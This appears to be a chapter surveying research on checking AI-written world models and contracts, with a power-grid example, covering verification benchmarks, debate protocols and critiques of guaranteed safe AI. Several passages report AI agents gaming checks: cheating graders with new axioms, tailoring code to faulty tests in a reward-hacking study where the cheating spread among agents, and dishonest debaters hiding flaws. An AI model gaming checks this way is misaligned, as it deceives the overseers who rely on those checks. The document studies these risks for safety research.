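A module can be wrong because its contract doesn't fit the contracts around it, or because it misdescribes the world. Computers are good at finding the first kind of error but much worse at finding the second.

### Contracts that don't fit

In 2025, language models were very bad at writing contracts for several functions at once. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 300 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program was a chain of two to five functions, with each function's output passed to the next. The researchers deleted the contracts and asked the models to restore them. Models had satisfied the verifier more than 58% of the time on earlier tests with single functions, but the paper reports a success rate of 3.69% on the chains. The best model,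 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 7% in eight tries.

The 3.69% doesn't match the paper's results table, in which the 13 models average about 1.3% after eight tries. The 2026 conference version of *Local Success Does Not Compose* adds 100 programs with more complicated connections. Its best result on the chains is 2%, with most models below 1%.

In a typical failure, one function correctly added up the digits of a number, but the contract the model wrote for it did not guarantee that the result is never negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so the verifier rejected the whole program. Xu and colleagues analysed 900 failures and attributed 39% to contracts that were too weak, too strong or incomplete for the functions around them. The verifier caught all of these faults, so nobody would have relied on the programs.

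To build the test, Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 translate the programs into Dafny, contracts included. It worked piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on the verifier's error messages, and succeeded in 564 of 1,200 attempts. When the same model had to restore the deleted contracts in eight separate tries, it succeeded on 3.3% of the programs. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limitation, but a simpler explanation may be that the models couldn't correct their work between tries.

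Later tests let models use the verifier as they worked. For *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues collected 849 tasks from eight real software projects, including an operating system and a storage system. In each task, a model must prove that one function meets its specification, and may assume that all the others meet theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 3% of the tasks on its first attempt, but 81% when it could run the verifier repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 94%, at an average cost of about $14 per task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single-model score on single functions in Dafny rose from about 68% to about 89%.

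Proofs that depend on much of a project stayed hard for longer. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 proof tasks from 23 projects. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 41% when the researchers selected the relevant definitions for it and 35% when it received as much of the project as it could read. Success fell as proofs relied on longer chains of definitions from the project. In Yang and colleagues' tests, human experts had already split many of the proofs into smaller steps. When the researchers removed those steps from 460 tasks, Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92% to 87%, but it was 41% on the hardest project, at $96 per task.

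By August 2026, agents could complete many whole projects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs for 43 projects. The strongest agent, based on GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications and finished 27 projects. Its failures clustered within projects, because several unproved specifications often needed the same missing insight. If the failures had been independent, its chance of finishing an average project, which has 63 specifications, would have been about one in 5,000.

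Agents failed most often on specifications stating that an output accounts for every relevant input, such as a rule that every hospital must appear in some district's demand. Specifications that just mentioned another module were hardly any harder to prove. Ye and colleagues also had to stop the agents from cheating the grader, for instance by rejecting proofs that relied on new axioms. Of the specifications that the strongest agent failed to prove, 14% failed because the grader rejected the proofs as cheating.

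*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2025 test of contract writing, and is much larger. It assigned one AI agent to each of the 210 functions in a program that reads security certificates. Each agent writes a contract for its own function and guesses the contracts of the functions it calls. When a guess is wrong, the agents exchange requests until the contracts fit. With Opus 4.5, the system proved in less than six hours that the program was free of every type of runtime error it checked for, such as division by zero or access to invalid memory, which had previously taken experts months.

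About 9% of the obligations in the agents' own contracts remained unproved, and the paper's soundness theorem applies only to parts of the program where the agents have proved every obligation. The proofs also don't show that the program accepts the right certificates. But writing contracts that fit is no longer nearly impossible, as it seemed in 2025, and models released since these tests probably do better.

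### Repairs that make a module less true

Automatic repair creates a new problem for world models. Lin and colleagues' agents can fix a mismatch by requesting stronger guarantees or weaker assumptions from another function, or by adding assumptions of their own. They can't change the code, so when an agent requests a stronger guarantee, the verifier checks whether the existing function meets it.

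An AI that writes a world model can usually change its modules as well. In the earlier example, the demand module was guaranteed to predict at most 1,000 MW, but the power line's limit was 950 MW. The AI could add code that caps the module's predictions at 950 MW. The module would then provably meet a stronger guarantee, and the wiring check would pass, but customers would still draw 1,000 MW on the hottest days.

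In five of Ye and colleagues' test runs, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one of its own. The agents proved all 250 specifications for the replacements, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The replacements were correct, only less efficient, because the specifications described what the programs had to do. A simpler module in a world model could lose much more than efficiency, like the demand module that satisfies its contract by always predicting 0 MW.

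When an agent adds an assumption to a function, any function that calls it has to satisfy the extra condition or pass it on. Such conditions can end up in the outer assumption of a composite world model. For example, an AI could resolve a predicted overload by lowering the maximum temperature in that assumption from 38 °C to 30 °C. The proof would be correct, but it would no longer cover the days when the grid is most likely to fail. After any automatic repair, reviewers should check which guarantees and outer assumptions have changed.

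*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes a method that derives each function's contract from the library's requirements and the needs of the function's callers, then turns the contracts into formal statements. According to the paper, most AI-assisted methods stop at individual functions, which typically leaves human reviewers to judge whether all the interfaces together meet the requirements.

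### Contracts in plain language

Some claims about the world, such as "customers won't notice a short price rise", are hard to express in formal logic. An AI could instead check contracts written in ordinary language, but this would lose the verifier's protection against confident mistakes.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) tested this approach on memory faults in C programs. A language model summarises what each function needs and does, then checks each function against the summaries of the functions it calls. Compared with giving the model the whole program at once, this reduced missed faults across three language models from 301 to 216, out of about 3,700, but increased false alarms from 863 to 948.

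The benefit depended heavily on the model. A small version of Qwen 3.5 missed 97 faults, down from 218, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 113, up from 65. Li and Song warn that an omission or mistake in a summary can cause errors in later checks. Reviewers of a world model face the same risk if they rely on an AI's summary of a neighbouring module.

Traditional verifiers make fewer mistakes because they can return "unknown". CPAchecker did so on 247 of 2,786 test cases and gave no wrong answers on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the summaries, answered every case and missed only four faults, but it raised 354 false alarms. On the grid, an "unknown" would hand control to the backup, while a wrong answer could let a dangerous schedule through.

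### Models that run but describe something else

Mechanical checks catch far fewer errors when the question is whether a model matches its subject. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn written descriptions of situations into small world models. They analysed 410 results, 135 of which described nine simple games with known rules. The researchers applied three kinds of check:

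- A mechanical audit tests whether the model runs and is consistent, for example whether the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one.
- A structural comparison measures how closely the model matches a reference that the researchers wrote. It ignores differences in names and covers the first three steps of play.
- A checklist tests whether the model includes the expected elements and avoids forbidden ones. The researchers wrote the criteria, and a program applied them.

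Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical audit and all 135 passed the checklist, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

The structural comparison combines two scores. Coverage is the share of the reference that appears in the AI's model, and precision is the share of the AI's model that also appears in the reference:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

The average F1 over the games was 0.37. A model that included half of the reference, and in which only a quarter of the content was correct, would score 0.33. All five language models tended to add material rather than leave it out. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the rules excluded, which increased its model to 101 states, and the checklist still passed it. A program that used this model to plan moves would consider strategies that don't exist in the game.

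Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, found that the share of formal models that run can fall while their match to a reference model rises. They asked older language models to write formal models of 400 short Python programs. The best, DeepSeek-V3, produced a runnable model for 66% of the programs within three tries, and those models contained about 50% of the states in the reference. When the researchers first rewrote each program as a list of explicit steps, only 56% of the formal models ran, but the match rose to 69%. Part of that rise could come from difficult programs dropping out, since the researchers could score only models that ran.

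### When several models are reasonable

A model can differ from the reference and still be correct. For example, one expert might divide electricity demand by district and another by type of customer. Djaffal and colleagues tested their comparison method on models they had written by hand for very simple situations. One scored only 0.68 because it divided events more finely than the reference did. The low scores for AI-written models therefore partly reflect differences in level of detail.

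The choice of game affected the scores more than the choice of language model. The average score was 0.63 for the easiest game and 0.10 for the hardest. When all five language models differ from the reference on the same game, Djaffal and colleagues suspect that the description allows several reasonable models of the game.

Some differences between models matter a great deal for safety, such as whether they include chance events. In 11 more open-ended situations, 10 of the valid models by Claude Opus 5 included chance events, compared with only one by GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the grid's specification limits the probability that a hospital loses power. A model without chance can only predict that the hospital will or won't lose power, so it may leave out a one-in-a-thousand risk.

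Identical requests also often gave different results. The researchers sent each request for a game three times, at the setting that normally produces the least variation. The three resulting game models were equivalent in only 15 of the 45 combinations of game and language model. In four of those 15, all three matched the reference, and in the other 11, all three differed from it.

This limits an automatic check in which developers ask an AI for several versions of a module and accept the module if the versions agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but the versions may agree only because the AI makes the same choice each time. Developers could get more from this check by comparing the versions' decisions instead of their structure. For example, they could run the same thousand schedules through two versions of the grid model and have an expert review every schedule that one version approves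 and the other rejects, so that the expert spends no time on harmless differences in detail.

When Djaffal and colleagues named a country in a description, most language models produced a model with a different structure. For a complaint about a manager, Llama 3.3 built a two-step path from evidence to punishment for India, but a chain of 16 states for a Native American setting in the United States. The checklist scores barely changed. Each version came from a single request, so some of these differences could be the same random variation that appeared with identical requests.

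The games also leave out the hardest part of judging a real module, which is the lack of a reference model. The researchers knew the games' rules because they had written them down, but nobody has a reference model of how a region's households use electricity. Even an exact match with an expert's model would show only that the AI and the expert agree.

### What people catch

Djaffal and colleagues designed a human review but have not yet carried it out. Reviewers would read only the description of the situation and label each feature as one that a model must, may or must not include. These labels would separate real errors from harmless differences. Without this review, the study can't show whether a careful reader would have noticed the invented bids.

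There is some indirect evidence that expert review misses errors. Ye and colleagues checked every definition and specification in their test by hand, and several errors still got through. AI agents helped to expose them, because an agent that couldn't prove a specification was allowed to prove that something was wrong with the test instead. It could show that:

- the reference program breaks a specification,
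- no possible program could satisfy a specification, or
- some specifications contradict one another, although a program could satisfy each of them alone.

A contradiction is easy to miss in module-level review. Suppose one contract guarantees that a district always draws at least 300 MW, and another guarantees that its demand falls to zero in a blackout. Each sounds plausible, so an expert who reads only one will see no problem. An agent could prove that no demand module can satisfy both. A computer can check the proof, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the agent. But Ye and colleagues point out that the method can't show that specifications mean what people intended.

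Review also takes a lot of time. Chen and colleagues had three experienced programmers check 400 formal models against the original programs and correct the models, which took two months. If they worked full time, they spent about two and a half hours on each program, and the programs were short exercises with exact definitions. Specifications for real systems can be much longer. In the hardest project that Yang and colleagues used, they averaged 2,037 lines per task. AI-written proofs also tend to be long. Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines where human experts had added nine, and some of its lines were unnecessary. Extra lines matter little in proofs that nobody reads, but in a world model they would add to the reviewers' work.

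None of these studies gave experts modules with known faults and counted how many the experts found. The studies therefore don't show whether reviewers miss more faults in long modules than in short ones, whether they overlook faults that span two modules, or how much help from AI improves their work.

Researchers could measure all three by planting faults in modules of different lengths and assigning the modules at random to experts with and without an AI assistant. Some faults would be visible inside one module, such as demand that rises with price. Others would appear only when someone reads two modules together, for example if one outputs average demand over an hour and the other takes peak demand as its input. They should also count how often experts reject correct modules, since an assistant that raises many false alarms could make reviewers slower and less attentive.

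The results would matter a lot, because even good reviewers miss some faults. Suppose 10 modules out of 100 contain a serious fault, and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a second reviewer independently catches 90% of the faults the first missed, that chance rises to about 90%. But experts with similar training may overlook the same faults. If the second reviewer catches only half of those the first missed, the chance is about 60%.

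### The work of reviewing 100 modules

Reading each module separately is only part of the work. Like 100 telephone features, 100 modules form 4,950 pairs that might interact, but explicit wiring reduces the number that people have to examine. If each module sends its output to three others, and no two modules are connected in both directions, the numbers are:

| Modules | Possible pairs | Recorded connections | Pairs assumed not to interact directly |
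|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 300 | 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 3,000 | 496,500 |

Suppose an expert needs a day to review a module and an hour to check a pair of modules. Reviewing the 100 modules then takes 100 working days. Checking every pair would take about 620 more days, but checking only the recorded connections would take about 38. With 1,000 modules, one person would need roughly 250 years to check every pair, or a year and a half to check only the recorded connections.

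The saving depends on the assumption that the other pairs don't interact directly. If 1% of the 4,650 unconnected pairs do, the model has about 46 hidden couplings. Reviewers could test the assumption by examining 300 of these pairs at random. The sample would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one hidden coupling if there were 46, but only about a 28% chance if there were five. The reviewers would still have to recognise any coupling in the sample.

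An AI could look at every unconnected pair first and pass the suspicious ones to experts. The experts' workload would depend on how often the AI raised false alarms. In Li and Song's tests, Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 23% of the fault-free cases. At that rate, experts would have to look at almost 1,100 harmless pairs, which would take about 135 days. This is much less than the 580 days they would need for all 4,650 pairs, but still more than they spend reading the modules. Examining pairs also wouldn't reveal effects that arise only when three or more modules act together.

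The assumption behind the wiring is much safer for ordinary programs. The 210 functions in Lin and colleagues' test form 21,945 pairs, but each agent looks only at its own function and the ones that function calls directly. It can ignore the rest because the program's text generally shows which functions call which. Functions can also affect one another through shared memory, so each contract lists the memory locations its function may change, and the verifier checks that the function changes nothing else.

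Even in programs, some connections are hard to find. A C program can choose which function to call while it is running, and Li and Song's system skips such calls if it can't work out in advance which function will run. Developers can at least list the skipped calls and investigate them.

Nobody can extract a list of missing connections from a region in this way. A verifier can confirm that the demand module uses only its declared inputs, but it can't confirm that real demand depends only on those inputs.

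## Does module review still work when the author is more capable than the reviewer?

An economist can reject a demand module in which customers use more electricity when the price rises, because economists understand how prices affect demand. But suppose an AI that understands the region better than any economist writes a module containing an unfamiliar term. The economist can't tell by reading the term whether it captures a real effect that no expert has noticed or is a mistake. Rejecting everything unfamiliar would lose much of the AI's advantage.

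### Mistakes that line up

Suppose a grid model has a separate demand module for each of 100 districts, and each module is wrong by 2 MW. If the errors are random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the estimate of total demand is typically wrong by about 20 MW. If every module is 2 MW too low, the total is 200 MW too low. A reviewer who compares one module with its district's records would consider 2 MW a minor error in both cases.

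An AI that writes all 100 modules could easily make the same mistake in each, such as assuming that people turn off their air conditioning at night. Developers could instead assign the modules to rival companies' AIs, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong. In the most surprising case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so more capable authors may be less independent of each other.

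Software engineers have long tried to benefit from independent authors through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system follows the majority output. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

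Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems and found a smaller gain. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

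A world model could use a more cautious version of the same method. Three different AIs could each write a demand module, and the verifier could accept a schedule only if it is safe under all three. A dangerous schedule would then pass only if all three modules had errors that made it look safe. However, reviewers would have more modules to check, and the verifier would reject more safe schedules. The programming studies also compare versions of the *same* program, so they don't measure whether errors in different modules are correlated, for example whether an AI that underestimates demand also overestimates what the power lines can carry.

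### Cheating that spreads

AI authors can also influence one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its program to pass the faulty test.

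Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

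Agents that write modules for one world model would probably share a code repository, which resembles Vaid's record. If one agent distorts a module to pass the wiring check, other agents may treat that module as a precedent. Reviewers would then face many small distortions in the same direction, each in a different expert's module.

The evidence applies only partly here. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit barely spread to fresh agents that received only a previous agent's notes. Of these, 39% cheated on the next problem when the previous agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% when it had seen none. The agents were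 also breaking an explicit rule rather than making honest mistakes, so the experiments show that agents' conduct can become correlated, but not that agents pick up one another's false beliefs about the world.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before the label is applied. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already labelled as accepted in the record. Developers of a world model could also let each module's author see the other modules' contracts but not their code. This would remove most of the shared record while still giving authors the information they need to make their modules fit.

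### Flaws that nobody can find

A case for safety can also fail as a whole even though no single step looks wrong. Researchers found this problem in debate, a method in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a human judge picks one. The debaters break the question into smaller ones until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often present an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody has published them. Suppose a debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above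 it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every range the judge looks at contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge, since the honest debater can explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried about their physics questions, where they couldn't find a reliable difference between flawed arguments and honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Suppose a safety guarantee depends on 500 modules all being right, and reviewers are justifiably 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 500 are right is below 1%.

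Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI is the prover and the other the estimator:

1. The prover divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim.
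4. A human judges the final, simple claim.

The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly predicts the error's direction. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which, so the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round of the same kind, it is off by one point. A prover that hides a flaw even from itself therefore gains almost nothing.

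The theorem states that for every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator that achieves this limit without needing vastly more computation:

average reward ≤ (share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here *d* is the number of times the prover divides a claim, η is a small error that more computation can reduce, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument meets this condition, can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, so the prover loses reward by answering wrongly.

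ρ is low for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because ten risks of 1% can add up to 10%. A composite model's guarantee is usually like the ten-subclaim case, since one false contract can invalidate it. If the prover splits such a guarantee into ten parts, then splits each part the same way twice more, it ends up with 1,000 contracts. Developers then need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal, which is hardly better than checking every contract. With a ρ of 2, they would need about eight debates. Backups lower ρ. For example, a hospital with two power supplies loses power only if both fail.

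The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, so in practice developers would have to find one through training. The bound on compute grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The result holds only on average over questions and assumes that the human's final judgements are correct. Three researchers who later joined the project corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem. The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it, much as a verifier can reject a safe schedule because it can't find a proof.

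A world model has an advantage over a pure argument because its modules make predictions that people can compare with measurements. If the demand module predicts 900 MW and the meters show 1,000 MW, a reviewer can see the error without being as capable as the author. Engineers can also check a long chain of modules at once by testing the composite model against data. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning from knowledge learned from data, and debate is designed for the first kind.

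But measurements can't show what will happen in a heatwave hotter than any on record, so the reviewer again depends on the module's reasoning, which may not be the AI's own. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often rely on concepts and experience that they can't turn into an argument a layperson could follow. An AI may similarly know things about the region that don't fit into a readable module. Developers could look for such gaps by asking the AI to predict demand directly and investigating where its predictions differ from the module's.

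### A planner that finds the model's mistakes

The verifier doesn't check random schedules. It checks the ones that the AI proposes after searching for schedules that are cheap and will pass.

Suppose the AI considers 1,000 schedules. Of these, 900 are safe, and 100 would overload a line but cost less than any of the safe ones. The world model correctly predicts 98 of the 100 overloads, so the verifier passes 902 schedules, including two dangerous ones. An operator who picked one of the 902 at random would face a 0.2% risk of an overload. But the AI, even with no bad intentions, picks the cheapest, which is one of the two dangerous ones. The line then overloads, even though the model was right about 99.8% of the schedules.

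Wider searches make the problem worse. If the model misses each dangerous schedule with an independent probability of 2%, a search that covers 10 of them has an 18% chance of finding one that passes, and a search that covers 100 has an 87% chance. If developers then reduce the probability of a miss to 0.1%, but a more capable AI considers 10,000 dangerous schedules, the chance rises above 99.99%. The exact figures would differ in practice because real misses would cluster, since a faulty module misjudges many similar schedules in the same way.

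Search can also make unrelated errors occur together. If the demand module's forecasts are too low in some conditions and the power-line module is too optimistic in others, the two errors may rarely coincide by chance. But a planner searching for cheap schedules will favour the conditions in which they do.

The best reply is to use cautious bounds instead of best estimates. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. Suppose a line's limit is 190 MW and the grid model never underestimates its load by more than 8 MW. If the verifier accepts only schedules with a predicted load of at most 182 MW, no accepted schedule will overload the line, however many schedules the AI searches.

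This protection requires reviewers to justify a limit that holds under every schedule the AI could propose. A margin that was wide enough for 99% of past schedules is not sufficient, because the planner may find a schedule among the other 1% or one unlike any in the past. Reviewers can often justify such a limit for a cable or a battery, but it is much harder to do for customer behavior, which may change in response to the AI's decisions.

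Ammann also suggests verifying that a solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so it couldn't choose among acceptable solutions to serve its own purposes. This doesn't solve the problem of model errors, because the cheapest schedule that passes may depend on one.

Another design she describes combines short-term guarantees with the backup controller. The verifier checks only that, over the next few steps, the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover, although the model could also misjudge which states those are. Operators could also choose at random among the schedules that pass. In the example, this would cut the risk from 100% to 0.2%, but the grid would usually run on a more expensive schedule.

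### What critics and defenders disagree about

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon have reliable bounds for the most serious dangers from AI. He points out that engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Biology is harder still. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but Dickson thinks predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years.

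He expected AI to help with proofs, but not to make a major difference to modelling until superintelligence arrived, which would be too late. AI has since become far better at proofs, and it now writes small world models and contracts that fit together, so some help with modelling has come sooner than he predicted. But models that run still often fail to match what they describe, and he considered getting that match right the hardest part.

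One reader objected that Dickson mainly answers stronger claims by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and treats the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues as if it made the same claims. Ammann defends a narrower claim. She recommends the approach for fields with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also argues that we can show a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body, by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the safe side.

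The narrower claim invites another objection. A commenter who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted complained that its advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supported formal verification as one approach among several but accused many papers of claiming too much. A supporter in the discussion of Ammann's reply argued that guarantees for each module and each connection confine the remaining error to the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and what people want. Even if this is right, errors in those two gaps are the ones that become hardest to find when the author is more capable than the reviewer.

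When a sceptic suggested that the hard part was a framework for composing world models, Dalrymple agreed and recommended working on it first. He expected failure there to be harmless, because nobody would release an AI's policy if the bounds were too loose to justify confidence in it. That is true if the bounds are loose and correct, but a tight, incorrect bound would allow the policy to be released.

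In her reply to critics, Ammann addressed the problem of a more capable author by keeping people in charge of the writing. She opposed fully automating world modelling because that would expose the result to the AI's mistakes or misalignment. Narrow AI systems would instead assist human experts, who would ideally be able to audit everything. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA leaves more of the writing to AI agents. She assumes that nobody will have to trust the agents blindly, but their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. ARIA is therefore monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI advances, and whether it can assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". Her earlier reply had presented the approach as a way to use powerful AI without necessarily aligning it. That claim is harder to defend if the same kind of AI writes the model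 that people use to check its actions.
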